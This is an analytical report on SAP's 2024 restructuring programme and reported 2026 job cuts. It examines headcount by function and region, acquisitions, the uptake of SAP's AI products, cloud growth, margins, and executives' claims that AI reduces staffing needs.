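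Any result of the yearly cuts is equally hard to find. SAP linked the fall in staff turnover by mid-2026 to its "restructuring and workforce transformation programs in 2025", which had raised the number of departures the year before. But those departures include people who left at the start of 2025 under the 2024 programme. The roughly 3,500 German leavers alone equal about 3 percent of SAP's staff, more than the 2.6-percentage-point fall in turnover. SAP's headcount rose from 108,929 in June 2025 to 112,019 a year later, and only about 500 of the additional employees came from companies it had bought in 2026. If SAP did remove 1 to 2 percent of its jobs in that time, it hired more people than it let go.

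## Which functions shrank and grew: SAP's headcount records

SAP has more employees than it had before the 2024 programme, and its headcount kept growing after the yearly cuts began. Some functions and regions gained staff while others lost them. SAP's quarterly statements list employees, in full-time equivalents, by region and functional area.

### The total since 2023

SAP ended 2023 with 107,602 employees, 3.9 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to Stock Analysis' *SAP SE Employees* (2026). That fall includes the staff who left with Qualtrics. By the end of March 2024, two months after SAP announced the programme, the total had risen slightly to 108,133, which suggests few people had left by then. It dropped to 105,315 in June, then rose to 107,583 in September and 109,121 in December. When SAP closed the programme in March 2025, it had 108,187 employees, 54 more than a year before.

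The December figure makes the recovery look stronger than it was, probably because it still includes the German leavers who stayed on the payroll until 31 December. SAP's *Earnings Release* (2025) gives an average headcount of 107,507 for the ends of January, February and March 2025. As the March figure was 108,187, January and February must have averaged about 107,200, some 1,950 below December. SAP had expected to end 2024 with about as many employees as it had that January. The December headcount was 1,500 above the end-of-2023 level, but the January and February 2025 average was about 400 below it. Both changes were small compared with the 9,000 to 10,000 positions the programme affected.

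SAP then grew to 110,650 employees at the end of 2025, 112,019 in June 2026 and roughly 113,000 in September. The last increase came despite the hiring freeze of July 2026. SAP completed its acquisitions of the data company Dremio and the AI research company Prior Labs that month (SAP, 2026), which explains part of the increase.

### Changes by function

The table starts in March 2024, just before most of the departures. Its figures come from SAP's quarterly statements and, for the two year-ends, from SAP's *Social Performance* page. "Cloud and software" covers the people who run the cloud and support the products, "services" covers mainly consultants, and "infrastructure" covers mostly internal IT and facilities.

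| Function | March 2024 | Dec. 2024 | March 2025 | Dec. 2025 | June 2026 | Change since March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and software | 13,122 | 13,646 | 13,862 | 14,557 | 14,752 | +1,630 (+12%) |
| Services | 18,763 | 18,770 | 18,639 | 18,691 | 18,741 | −22 (0%) |
| Research and development | 36,540 | 37,590 | 36,902 | 37,965 | 38,309 | +1,769 (+5%) |
| Sales and marketing | 28,032 | 26,983 | 26,671 | 26,823 | 27,382 | −650 (−2%) |
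| General and administration | 6,723 | 6,971 | 6,949 | 7,337 | 7,415 | +692 (+10%) |
| Infrastructure | 4,953 | 5,161 | 5,164 | 5,277 | 5,419 | +466 (+9%) |
| **Total** | **108,133** | **109,121** | **108,187** | **110,650** | **112,019** | **+3,886 (+4%)** |

Sales and marketing is the only function that clearly shrank. It lost 1,361 employees in the year to March 2025 and was the only function to decline in all three regions SAP reports. Its headcount reached a low of 26,467 in June 2025 and has since regained more than half of what it had lost.

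Headcount grew fastest in cloud and software, in percentage terms. SAP's quarterly cloud revenue rose by 60 percent between early 2024 and mid-2026, from €3.9 billion to €6.3 billion, so it naturally needed more people to run the cloud. Services revenue fell by 5 percent over the same period, while the number of consultants hardly changed. The growth in cloud staff and the decline in sales staff both fit the shift from licences to subscriptions that had already driven SAP's restructurings before 2024. SAP could have ended up with much the same mix of staff without any efficiency gains from AI.

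Administration has grown by a tenth, which is harder to explain because SAP had promised synergies from reorganising its operations. SAP may have moved people between categories. If an operations team moved from a sales unit to a central department, for example, sales would shrink and administration would grow without anyone leaving. The figures do not separate such transfers from hiring and departures.

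These are also net figures, so the table would look the same whether Services had kept nearly all the same consultants since March 2024 or replaced several thousand of them. The counts don't show the age or skills of those who left, or whether AI now does their work.

SAP's *Mitarbeitende*, an overview of its workforce data, shows that the number of women rose by 1,823 between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the number of men by 1,221. Women accounted for about 60 percent of the net growth, although they had made up only 35 percent of staff at the start. SAP may have lost older, mostly male employees to early retirement and hired a more mixed group, but a change in recruitment unrelated to the programme could also explain the figures.

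### Replacement hiring and acquisitions

The roughly 3,500 departures in Germany show how SAP could cut thousands of jobs and hardly shrink. SAP's headcount in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA), including Germany, fell by only 497 between March 2024 and March 2025. If all 3,500 had left by then, SAP must have added about 3,000 people in other German jobs or elsewhere in the region, on top of replacing ordinary leavers.

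The same calculation works for the whole company. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 people in affected positions left and the other 2,000 retrained and stayed. Headcount rose by 54 over the year, so SAP would have needed 8,054 additional people. It gained 912 through acquisitions in 2024 and would have had to hire the other 7,100 or so. The real number of leavers is unknown, but SAP clearly hired thousands of people while paying thousands of others to leave.

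Most of the 912 probably came from WalkMe, a maker of software that guides users through other programs, which SAP bought in September 2024. Acquisitions brought another 375 employees in 2025 and 503 in the first half of 2026, when SAP bought the data management company Reltio. Together, these 1,790 employees account for 46 percent of SAP's headcount growth since March 2024. Without them, SAP would have grown by about 2,100 employees, or 2 percent, in more than two years. This is an estimate because some of the acquired staff may have left and been replaced by new hires.

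Heise online reported that SAP has added about 15,000 jobs since the programme. That can't be the net increase, because headcount in September 2026 was only about 7,700 above its June 2024 low and about 4,900 above its March 2024 level.

The figure of 15,000 is probably too low as a count of everyone who joined SAP. If the turnover rates SAP reported for mid-2025 and mid-2026 are yearly, about 15,000 people left between June 2024 and June 2026. Headcount rose by 6,704 in that time, so nearly 22,000 people must have joined.

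The figure makes most sense as replacements plus growth. If all 10,000 affected employees left, SAP needed 10,000 people to replace them and about 4,900 more to reach its September 2026 headcount, or about 14,900 in total. The number is reasonable on that reading, but it excludes replacements for ordinary turnover and depends on nobody having retrained. It also includes employees of companies SAP bought, whose jobs already existed.

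### The shift towards Asia

Most of the growth since March 2024 was in Asia-Pacific and Japan, where SAP added 2,443 employees. EMEA gained 1,813, while the Americas lost 370. Acquisitions added more than 700 employees in the Americas. Without them, headcount there would have fallen by nearly 1,100, or about 4 percent.

More than 90 percent of the Asian increase was in development and in cloud and software. In the year to March 2025, SAP's development staff shrank by 307 in EMEA and 190 in the Americas but grew by 859 in Asia. These numbers fit SAP's practice of accepting volunteers whose work it could move to a cheaper country. They don't prove that the work moved, because the Asian region includes high-wage countries such as Japan and Australia, and new staff may have worked on new products.

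Development headcount in EMEA later recovered to 18,741 in June 2026, 626 more than in March 2024, so SAP has been hiring developers in both regions.

Fewer than half of SAP's employees work in Germany, although some press coverage of the reported 2026 plan claimed that most do. EMEA, which includes Germany, had 51,345 employees in June 2026, or 46 percent of the total. At least 54 percent of SAP's staff therefore work under labour laws other than Germany's, whatever protection a German job guarantee may offer.

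### Which functions the 2024 programme affected

In its accounts for the first quarter of 2024, SAP broke down the 2024 programme's expense by function. It booked about 70 percent of the programme's final cost in that quarter. Neither SAP's announcement of the programme nor Klein's letter to shareholders named target functions.

| Function | Restructuring expense, first quarter of 2024 | Share of expense | Share of staff, March 2024 |
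|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | €956 million | 43% | 34% |
| Sales and marketing | €622 million | 28% | 26% |
| Services | €425 million | 19% | 17% |
| Cloud and software | €123 million | 5% | 12% |
| General and administration | €116 million | 5% | 6% |

The breakdown has no separate line for infrastructure, which employed the remaining 5 percent of staff.

The restructuring cost SAP the most in development, both in total and per employee. SAP set aside about €26,000 per development employee, including those who stayed, compared with about €22,000 in sales and €9,000 in cloud and software. If each affected position had cost the same, about 3,400 of the 8,000 positions SAP then expected to affect would have been in development.

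The true number may be lower, because developers' departures may have cost more. Half of them worked in EMEA, where many leavers took costly German early retirement. But the headcount figures also suggest that many developers left. Between December 2024 and March 2025, just after the German departure date, EMEA's headcount fell by 1,766. Development accounted for 1,011 of that, or 57 percent of the net loss, although it had only 37 percent of the region's staff.

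Development still had 362 more employees in March 2025 than a year earlier. SAP spent close to €1 billion restructuring its development staff and ended up with a slightly larger group, with more of it in Asia. It seems to have replaced some skills and locations with others. If AI made developers more productive, SAP used the gain to do more development work rather than to employ fewer developers.

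### The functions in focus in 2026

The accounts show that development was already the most expensive part of the 2024 programme, followed by sales, the other reported focus of the new cuts. Together they accounted for 70 percent of the expense SAP booked in early 2024. The reported focus on development is therefore less new than Cornelißen's contrast with 2024 suggests.

The two functions employed 65,691 people in June 2026, or 59 percent of SAP's staff. This figure is an approximation because SAP's research and development category may not match what Bloomberg's sources meant by product and engineering. Some product staff could work in marketing or cloud operations.

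| Function, June 2026 | EMEA | Americas | Asia-Pacific and Japan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 18,741 | 5,883 | 13,685 | 38,309 |
| Sales and marketing | 12,315 | 10,050 | 5,017 | 27,382 |
| **Both** | **31,056** | **15,933** | **18,702** | **65,691** |

If SAP spread 10,000 cuts evenly across the company, about 5,900 would fall on these two functions, so SAP would have to cut more than that for the plan to be focused on them. If they bore 8,000 of the cuts, they would lose 12 percent of their jobs, and the rest of the company would lose about 4 percent. If they bore all 10,000, they would lose 15 percent.

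If SAP applied the highest quota WirtschaftsWoche reported, 20 percent, to all of development and sales, it would cut about 13,100 jobs. That is well above the figure Bloomberg's sources gave, even before any cuts elsewhere. Unless SAP is planning a much larger programme, the highest quotas can apply only to some departments within these functions.

SAP was still expanding both functions shortly before the report. In the first half of 2026, it added 559 employees in sales and marketing and 344 in development, together about two-thirds of its headcount growth. Some of these employees joined through the Reltio acquisition, though SAP doesn't say how many of the acquired staff worked in each function. Over the twelve months to June 2026, development grew by 1,135 employees, more than twice the 400 to 500 data scientists that Klein says SAP still needs.

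A plan to cut these functions from early 2027 would therefore reverse a recent expansion. It could still be consistent with that expansion if SAP had been hiring people with different skills from those it now wants to cut, as it seems to have done in 2024. The number of development staff might then change little again. But Asam expects headcount to fall this time, so SAP would have to replace fewer of the people who leave than it did after the 2024 programme.

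## Whether the shift to AI products worked

One stated aim of the 2024 programme was to focus more on Business AI. SAP has since released many AI products, and its cloud business has kept growing quickly. But the cloud business grew at about the same rate before most of these products existed, and SAP's revenue tables don't show how much customers pay for AI. By March 2026 Klein was telling staff that the company had to transform itself again.

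### What SAP built

In *Letter from the CEO*, his message to shareholders about 2024, Klein wrote that the programme had moved "additional resources to growth areas such as Business AI", but he did not give an amount. He reported that SAP had released more than 130 AI functions by the end of 2024, more than it had planned. By then, Joule could carry out 1,300 tasks on request, covering 80 percent of the tasks SAP's users perform most often.

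The programme can't have contributed much to that first batch of products. It saved SAP little before January 2025, and Asam expected hiring to speed up only in the second half of 2024. Apart from any staff SAP retrained early on, the people who built those products were probably already working on AI.

SAP's 2025 and 2026 releases are a fairer test. In May 2026, at its customer conference Sapphire, the company presented the "Autonomous Enterprise", a group of products in which AI agents carry out routine office work. Employees use them through Joule Work, a workspace where they describe what they want done instead of opening several programs. Joule Assistants, each responsible for an area such as purchasing or billing, then divide the job among specialised agents. SAP plans to have more than 200 of these agents, according to Deutscher.

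In its conference guide, SAP (2026) describes what the assistants should do. If an employee needs twenty laptops, for example, an assistant picks the right purchasing channel, fills in the order form and suggests suppliers. Other assistants later record the delivery and process the invoice. At the end of the month, an accounting assistant has its agents post entries, reconcile accounts across subsidiaries and look for discrepancies, work that staff would otherwise do by hand.

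Much of this was not yet on general sale in May. SAP planned to release the first purchasing assistants in June and others in September. Joule Work's web version was open only to customers in an early-adopter scheme, with general release planned for the second half of the year. Even if SAP kept to this schedule, customers had used the first purchasing assistants for only about five months when Bloomberg reported the new job cuts, which is too short to judge the Autonomous Enterprise as a product. The schedule also meant that SAP took more than two years after announcing the 2024 programme to bring its main AI offering to market.

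SAP also bought companies to get some of the technology it needed for AI. It paid €1,076 million for Reltio, whose software keeps a company's customer and supplier records consistent so that AI agents can rely on them. That is more than the almost €1 billion that Klein promised in early 2024 for AI over two years. SAP expected its July purchases of Dremio and Prior Labs to reduce its 2026 operating profit by more than €100 million.

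SAP's research and development spending rose by 8 percent in the first half of 2026, to €3.55 billion. Revenue also rose by 8 percent, so the share spent on research and development stayed at about 18 percent. SAP may well have moved money towards AI within that budget, but it doesn't publish a breakdown that would show it.

### Contracts that include AI

SAP's preferred measure of success is the share of new cloud contracts that include AI. In SAP's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Financial Results*, Klein said such contracts made up two-thirds of cloud order entry, the value of new cloud contracts, in the last quarter of 2025, and called Business AI "a main driver for growth". According to the stock market site MarketBeat, the share had risen by more than 20 percentage points in three months. Ninety percent of the 50 largest deals included AI or Business Data Cloud, SAP's product for combining data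 from different systems.

A contract can include AI without the customer using it or paying much for it. Suppose a manufacturer signs a €10 million cloud contract, of which €100,000 is for AI functions. If SAP counts the full value of any contract that includes AI, it counts €10 million, although the AI accounts for 1 percent of the price. It would count the same amount if it had added the AI for free to win the order, or if nobody at the manufacturer ever opened Joule.

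A few large customers can also dominate the measure. Deals worth more than €5 million made up 71 percent of the quarter's cloud orders, according to ASUG, the association of SAP users in the Americas. If most of those contracts contained some AI, the measure would be close to two-thirds whatever smaller customers did. A rise of 20 percentage points in a single quarter also looks more like a change in how SAP packaged its offers than in how customers work.

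Klein wrote that more than 34,000 cloud customers were using Business AI at the end of 2024. A year later, according to MarketBeat, management said that about 60 percent of cloud customers were actively using SAP's AI, that another 20 percent were adopting it, and that use of Joule had grown ninefold. These figures are a better measure of whether the shift worked than the contract share, but they come from SAP and depend on what counts as a user. Klein's letter includes the automatic reading of delivery notes in Business AI, so a company that used nothing else might be among the 34,000. Use of Joule could also have grown ninefold from a very low level. It would be more useful to know how many employees at each customer use the AI every week, and for what.

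The evidence is better that some of the products work for some customers. On the April 2026 results call, transcribed in MarketBeat's *SAP Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026), Klein said that Daimler's North American truck business had used SAP's AI to raise its win rate on bids to fleet customers from 10 percent to more than 40 percent, with a benefit of €70 million within a year. The German manufacturer Hörmann analyses complicated construction tenders in hours instead of weeks. SAP chose these examples, and the truck maker's success may also reflect its prices or market conditions, but the time saved on tenders is a direct and plausible effect.

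In his letter about 2024, Klein set a target of making every Joule user 30 percent more efficient by the end of 2025. Other examples he reported in April 2026 can be roughly compared with that target: a 20 percent rise in productivity among 1,500 developers at Bosch Digital, project stages up to 20 percent faster at the consultancy KPMG, and projects up to 30 percent shorter at EY. Only the best result at EY reaches the target, and none of the three figures measures the gain for the average user.

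On the same call, Klein conceded that large-scale adoption of AI in companies "is still in its early stages". That is hard to reconcile with 60 percent of cloud customers being active users, unless most of them use AI only lightly.

By October he could report that hundreds of customers had taken out new subscriptions to get access to Joule, according to Wheatley (2026) in *SAP delivers record quarterly revenue as its autonomous enterprise strategy picks up*. This was more concrete, because these customers had at least made a separate decision to have the product. The number is still small for SAP, since even 900 subscriptions would equal less than 3 percent of the 34,000 customers Klein had counted as AI users almost two years earlier. But Joule Work was new, so the low number is not a sign of failure.

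### Cloud growth and the missing AI revenue

The table shows SAP's current cloud backlog, its contracted cloud revenue due within twelve months. Growth is at constant exchange rates, which removes the effect of a rising or falling euro.

| End of September | Current cloud backlog | Growth over one year | Cloud revenue, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €15.4 billion | 29% | about €4.35 billion |
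| 2025 | €18.8 billion | 27% | €5.29 billion |
| 2026 | €24.1 billion | 26% | €6.67 billion |

The backlog figures come from SAP's quarterly statements, most recently SAP (2026). *SAP Q3 earnings report* (Singh, 2025) gives the cloud revenue for 2025, and the 2024 figure is derived from the 22 percent growth SAP reported a year later.

The cloud business has grown by more than half in two years. SAP's total cloud backlog, which includes revenue due after the next twelve months, rose from €63 billion at the end of 2024 to €77 billion at the end of 2025. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Wheatley that the record revenue was strong evidence that SAP's strategy for AI and agents was working. Klein said AI was the main reason customers had moved to the cloud during the quarter.

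The growth rates give this view little support. The backlog grew fastest in the year to September 2024, when SAP had only just begun to sell Joule and had no agents like its current ones. Growth then slowed slightly while more and more contracts included AI. If AI had created much new demand, one would expect growth to have sped up.

SAP could reply that percentage growth is harder to sustain as a business gets larger. At constant exchange rates, the backlog grew by about €4.2 billion in the year to September 2025 and by €4.9 billion the following year. Without AI, growth might have slowed more. Even if AI earns SAP little directly, it could also encourage customers to move to the cloud, because they need SAP's cloud software to use the new assistants. The last two arguments are reasonable, but neither can be checked against SAP's published figures. The move from licences to subscriptions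 was also well under way before 2023.

Some of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 did not come from demand for AI. SAP booked revenue from earlier quarters after several customers overcame financial difficulties, according to trend.at's *SAP wächst stark im Cloudbestand und wird optimistischer* (2026). The three companies it had bought contributed another €49 million, 鲍 (2026) reports in *欧洲最大软件公司SAP三季度营收首破100亿欧元，云积压订单增长28%再新高* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That was less than 4 percent of the year-on-year increase in quarterly cloud revenue, and the purchases reduced IFRS operating profit by €59 million.

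AI revenue would largely show whether the shift worked, but SAP doesn't report it separately. It divides cloud revenue into the Cloud ERP Suite (its main business programs), a smaller group of additional products, and rented computing infrastructure. In October 2025, SAP (2025) listed AI as one of the offerings in the Cloud ERP Suite, along with software for finance, purchasing, supply chains and personnel. The suite brought in €5.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total doesn't show how much customers paid for AI.

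Klein expects usage-based charges to make up a growing share of SAP's cloud revenue as the company expands its AI business. If SAP published that share, outsiders would have a measure of AI sales that doesn't depend on what a contract includes.

### Customers' doubts about the earlier products

Bloomberg reported in late February 2026 that customers, resellers and investors doubted the price and value of SAP's flagship AI product. Yahoo Finance's *SAP Reorganizes Board as CEO Klein to Focus on Developing AI*, a reprint of a later Bloomberg article, repeats the finding. According to Dina, Bloomberg's November report on the job cuts again described problems with customers over earlier AI products. Neither account gives the number of dissatisfied customers or specifies what went wrong. The resellers' doubts still matter because resellers earn money when SAP's products sell and have little reason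 to criticize them.

Klein's remarks to analysts in April partly confirm the criticism. He said that agents often did not yet understand a company's data and processes well enough to give highly accurate results. That is a serious problem in accounting, where a wrong entry can be worse than a late one. It also weakens SAP's main argument for its AI, that SAP knows its customers' processes better than any rival.

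SAP answered mainly with new products. Klein announced "fundamental changes" to its product range in May, meant to give the agents this missing knowledge, and the Autonomous Enterprise followed. He answered the doubts about value by pointing to customers such as Daimler's truck business, and six months later he could add the new Joule subscriptions. He could not yet point to many customers who had let agents take over an important process. In April he had said that agents needed to be more accurate before customers could do so on a large scale.

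### The share price

Investors' doubts had a much more visible effect. SAP's shares had gained nearly 70 percent in 2024, the year of the restructuring. In 2026 they fell sharply, then recovered most of the loss:

- **29 January:** The shares dropped by more than 15 percent in early trading after SAP published its annual results, ASUG reports. The current cloud backlog had grown by 25 percent instead of the expected 26 percent.
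- **First quarter:** The shares lost 28 percent. Asam linked the fall to the "SaaS apocalypse debate", the fear that AI will make much subscription software unnecessary.
- **July:** They reached a low of under €130.
- **October:** They had risen by more than half from that low, according to trend.at.
- **17 November:** They fell below €209 during trading, according to *SAP rutscht ab* (2026), on the day SAP announced Saueressig's departure.

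The shares lost about €75 in the first half, so they probably started the year at a little over €200. If so, they had recovered nearly all of the year's loss by mid-November, nine days before Bloomberg's report. SAP was not planning cuts while its share price was collapsing, although the planning may have begun closer to the low in July, when it froze hiring.

SAP explained each stage differently. In its annual reporting, it attributed the weaker share price in late 2025 to market sentiment "rather than fundamentals". Klein blamed the slower backlog growth in January on the type of contract. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he said that very large customers were paying more in later years and less in the first. SAP had also signed more government contracts that the customer could cancel at will, which it leaves out of the backlog. Together these had reduced growth by about one percentage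 point. Klein's explanation is specific and fits the record total backlog, though he had the most reason to offer it.

Klein said that less than 40 percent of SAP's cloud revenue in 2025 was tied to named users, in reply to fears that AI agents will replace the human users SAP charges for. SAP charges for the rest by other measures, such as the customer's own revenue or the computer memory it uses. Cloud revenue was €21.02 billion, so up to €8.4 billion depended on the number of users. If customers cut their users by a tenth and SAP did not raise its prices, it would lose up to €840 million a year, or 4 percent of its cloud revenue, which would hurt the company but not threaten it. Klein's answer is less convincing against the other fear, that customers will build cheap replacements with AI, because a customer who leaves stops paying all of these charges.

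SAP's share price is a poor test of its AI products. Shares in other business software companies fell at the same time, so investors were mostly judging what AI might do to the whole industry. Neither the fall nor the later recovery shows whether customers like Joule.

In January 2026 SAP also announced that it would buy back up to €10 billion of its own shares by the end of 2027. By the end of September it had spent about €4.2 billion, more than the whole 2024 programme cost. Companies often present job cuts as a way to free money for AI. SAP may prefer to fund AI that way, but buybacks on this scale suggest that it could pay for AI without cutting jobs.

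### The board changes of 2026

On 2 March 2026 Klein told staff in a companywide email that he would hand over the sales department to concentrate on AI. Bloomberg's *SAP CEO Klein Reorganizes Board to Focus on Developing AI* (2026) reports that Thomas Saueressig, the board member responsible for customers after they bought SAP's software, would take over sales as chief customer officer on 1 April. Klein wrote in the email that AI was developing rapidly, that "we need to keep pace", and that SAP once again had to transform itself "end to end, going all in on AI".

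Klein also confirmed that Muhammad Alam, the head of product and engineering, would not renew his contract when it ended in March 2027, and said the reasons were personal. In a letter to shareholders, SAP (2026) repeated that explanation on behalf of the supervisory board, which appoints the executives, and added that it had wanted Alam to stay.

Klein took over most of Alam's duties long before that date. From 1 July the two main product units, one for the business programs and one for the AI platform, reported directly to him. Alam kept a unit of fewer than 2,000 people, according to *Project Fuji*, an article on the IT news site it-daily. That is small compared with SAP's total development staff. SAP said it made the change early to reduce distraction during the handover, according to ERP Today's *SAP Announced Product Leadership Reorganizations Around AI and the Autonomous Suite*.

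Saueressig's departure followed on 17 November, less than eight months after he took over sales. SAP (2026) said he had decided to pursue an opportunity elsewhere, and Dina reports that he will run the German cloud provider Ionos.

The reorganisation suggests that Klein was dissatisfied with SAP's progress in AI. If he had believed that the effort begun in 2024 was working, he would have had little reason to give up sales, take direct charge of the products and tell staff that the company needed another transformation. He may also have thought that the earlier effort was adequate for its time and that AI had since advanced, which is the explanation he gave in his email.

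The departures of Alam and Saueressig are weaker evidence. Deutscher links both to SAP's turn towards AI, but Alam cited personal reasons and Saueressig has a new company to run. Executives often give polite reasons for leaving, so these explanations don't rule out a disagreement, but no published account describes one. The departures also don't show that either executive was responsible for any weakness in the earlier products. Klein was chief executive throughout and shared responsibility equally with them for the decision to build SAP's future around Business AI.

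If SAP goes ahead with the reported 2026 plan, Klein will be directly responsible for most of the affected product staff. In sales, Saueressig will be handing over to Emmanuel Raptopoulos, an interim replacement who will have to deal with the cuts before SAP names a permanent successor.

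## Whether AI reduced the need for staff

In January 2024 SAP also promised "AI-driven efficiencies" in its own operations. If AI has delivered them, SAP should now need fewer people for the same work, or get more done with the same number. SAP has not said how many jobs AI has made unnecessary. It has released some figures on how many employees have AI tools, and Klein has estimated developers' productivity. SAP's profit margin has also risen steeply since early 2024, but lower share-based pay accounts for about half of the largest increase.

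### AI in SAP's own work

By 2025 SAP had more than 180 internal AI uses in operation, according to slides by Malik, an SAP AI product manager, in *Transforming End-to-End Processes with AI*. More than 100,000 employees had Joule, and 6,000 developers, about one in six of SAP's development staff, had generative AI tools. The personnel department used AI for tasks that each make up a small part of someone's job, including improving job descriptions, drafting interview questions, explaining payslips and processing health insurance documents.

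The slides also report more than 55 million prompts on SAP's internal AI platform. That would be about 550 for each employee with Joule, but Malik doesn't say what period the total covers, and automated programs may have sent some of the prompts. The figure measures use, and an employee can use AI often without saving much time.

The only financial figure is a "potential value" of at least €100 million "in pipeline", which SAP hoped to gain. No period or method of calculation is given. Malik also lists "unclear return on investment" and "low user adoption" among the drawbacks of adding AI to one step of a process at a time. He recommends tracking productivity after AI is introduced, but gives no productivity results for SAP.

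Klein gave a more specific figure on the July 2026 results call, transcribed in *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In his prepared remarks, he said AI tools were raising developers' productivity by "up to 30%". Answering questions later, he twice called 30 percent the average. If 30 percent is instead the best result, the average could be half that.

He didn't explain how SAP measures productivity either. A developer might spend a third of the week writing code and the rest on meetings, testing and design. If AI makes only the coding 30 percent faster, the developer gets about 8 percent more done overall. SAP would need to count finished features, not lines of code, to know which figure applies.

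If the 30 percent applied to everything SAP's 38,309 development employees did in June 2026, about 29,500 people could do the same work, roughly 8,800 fewer. Klein's estimate could therefore justify much of a 10,000-job cut, but only if SAP wants no more software than before. Klein told analysts that SAP was replacing requests for ordinary features with work on AI agents but could not stop developing the old features overnight. SAP's developers therefore had both kinds of work to do for the time being.

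Klein gave no productivity figure for functions other than development. He said more than 3,000 consultants were helping over 2,000 customers adopt AI, so SAP had found those consultants other work. SAP was about to give its staff the desktop version of Joule Work, which he expected to raise productivity in all functions.

### What Klein and Asam said about jobs

When SAP announced the 2024 programme, Klein said AI could speed up coding, contract checks and sales pitches (Chen, 2024, *Capital Calls*, Reuters Breakingviews). Chen concluded that SAP needed fewer employees because AI was already letting staff do more. That conclusion was probably premature, because SAP had launched Joule only four months earlier, and more than a year later most of its developers still did not have the AI tools that Malik counted.

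Asam gave a different account of the programme that summer. In Börsen-Zeitung's *We need to listen more carefully to our employees*, he said the voluntary departures would help SAP "better distribute resources globally" and bring in people with skills that would be in demand. Neither reason depends on AI, although he had told Fortune (2024) in April that he was dedicated to using AI to raise productivity at SAP.

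Over the next two years, the executives' forecasts became more drastic:

- **January 2025:** Klein predicted that AI would do 80 percent of coding but that developers' jobs would change, not disappear, according to TechBriefly (2026).
- **July 2025:** As SAP moved to yearly cuts, Klein said AI would support sales preparation, documentation and software development. Particle.news' *SAP Shifts to Annual 1–2% Staff Cuts* adds that SAP planned to invest an extra €2 billion in German research and development by 2027.
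- **August 2025:** Klein told Time that 60 to 70 percent of jobs could "go digital", in the words of Fore (2025), in *CFO of $320 billion software firm*. TechBriefly attributes this estimate to Asam, apparently by mistake.
- **September 2025:** Asam told Business Insider that "for the same volume of output we can afford to have less people".
- **June 2026:** Klein told the Australian Financial Review there was a chance that in three to four years there would be "actually no one developing software inside SAP any more", as quoted in HCAMag's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI*.

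Asam's remark is the most direct statement that AI reduces the need for staff. Landymore reports for the technology site Futurism that Business Insider asked Asam whether SAP wanted to use its AI coding tools to produce more code with the same number of employees. Asam replied that some tasks were now automated, which would let SAP employ fewer people if its output stayed the same. But SAP's headcount continued to rise, which could happen even if he was right about automation, because its business was growing by about 10 percent a year.

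Klein made a similar qualification in his interview with Time. He said SAP would "definitely not" need the same number of developers, salespeople and consultants "with the job profiles that they have today", and that it would need more data scientists. Both statements could be true if SAP kept the same number of staff but changed their jobs. The same applies to his 2026 forecast about developers, because he had said in April that they would move from writing code to building data layers and redesigning business processes. SAP might then have no "software developers" in 2030 but still employ many of the same people to build AI agents.

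Klein has a commercial reason to make such predictions, since SAP sells AI and would benefit if customers believed AI had transformed SAP itself. But his forecast about developers is also risky for him, because if AI can write SAP's software without them, customers may ask why they should keep renting it. That fear pushed down SAP's share price in 2026. An executive thinking only of sales would probably have chosen a safer example, so Klein may well believe his forecast.

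At the start of July 2026, SAP was still presenting AI as a way to keep people employed. It told the New York Times that it was encouraging workers to use AI to invent new, more valuable jobs and so avoid layoffs, according to Techmeme's *German software giant SAP says*, a summary of Jim Tankersley's article. SAP's head of people in the UK, Meredith Van Eeuwen, told Raconteur that AI takes routine tasks away from junior staff and gives them time to learn higher-level skills. Later in July, Klein told analysts there was "no need anymore" to hire more people in development, apart from a few experts.

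That is the closest either of them has come to describing an effect AI had already had on staffing, and it concerned jobs SAP would not create. Neither has named a team that shrank because AI took over its work.

### Profit margins since early 2024

If AI saves labour, SAP's costs should grow more slowly than its revenue, as they did in the year to the first quarter of 2025. Revenue rose by 12 percent, while research spending was flat and sales and marketing spending fell by 2 percent. The non-IFRS operating margin (adjusted operating profit as a share of revenue) rose from 19.1 to 27.2 percent. SAP credited the 2024 programme with part of the improvement but did not mention AI in that explanation.

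The last column of the table shows the margin without share-based pay, whose cost rises and falls with the share price. The figures come from SAP's quarterly statements or are calculated from them.

| Quarter | Revenue | Non-IFRS operating margin | Share-based pay | Margin before share-based pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2024 | €8.04 billion | 19.1% | €688 million | 27.6% |
| First quarter 2025 | €9.01 billion | 27.2% | €420 million | 31.9% |
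| First quarter 2026 | €9.55 billion | 30.0% | €285 million | 33.0% |
| Second quarter 2025 | €9.03 billion | 28.5% | €529 million | 34.3% |
| Second quarter 2026 | €9.88 billion | 27.8% | €468 million | 32.5% |

Lower share-based pay accounted for 3.9 of the 8.2 percentage points by which SAP's margin rose in the year to early 2025. It also explains why research spending appeared flat. Excluding share-based pay, SAP spent 6 percent more on research than a year earlier and 2 percent more on sales and marketing.

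Lower cloud running costs contributed about another 1.1 points. Excluding share-based pay, SAP spent 26.5 cents running its cloud for every euro of cloud revenue in early 2024, and 24.5 cents a year later. AI may have helped run the data centres, but SAP also centralised its cloud operations in that period, and a larger cloud business can spread its fixed costs over more customers.

The remaining 3.2 points came from all SAP's other costs, which rose by only 3 percent while revenue rose by 12 percent. Any savings from AI would mostly be in these 3.2 points, along with those from the 2024 programme. SAP expected the programme to save €0.7 billion a year, which would be €175 million a quarter if spread evenly, or 1.9 points of margin. Much of that saving could come from replacing well-paid older employees or moving work to cheaper countries.

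However, the development figures do not clearly show savings from the departure of highly paid staff. Research spending per development employee, again without share-based pay, rose by about 5 percent in the year to March 2025, even though SAP had paid many expensive German developers to leave and hired more people in Asia. Pay rises and spending on technology may have hidden the savings. AI should have had its largest effect in development, but headcount there was slightly higher in early 2025.

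Sales is the better candidate for a reduction in work. SAP brought in 12 percent more revenue with 5 percent fewer sales and marketing staff. AI may have helped the remaining staff prepare pitches, as Klein had suggested. But partner companies also sell SAP's software, which saves SAP some sales work on every contract they win. Klein said in July 2026 that partners' cloud sales were growing much faster than SAP's own, and he attributed this to changes SAP had made over the previous two years. Existing subscriptions also bring in revenue each year without a new sales campaign.

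The 2026 margins provide even less evidence of savings from AI. The non-IFRS margin for the first half rose from 27.8 to 28.9 percent, but share-based pay fell by €196 million because of the lower share price. Excluding share-based pay, the margin fell from 33.1 to 32.7 percent, even though SAP was using far more AI than in 2024.

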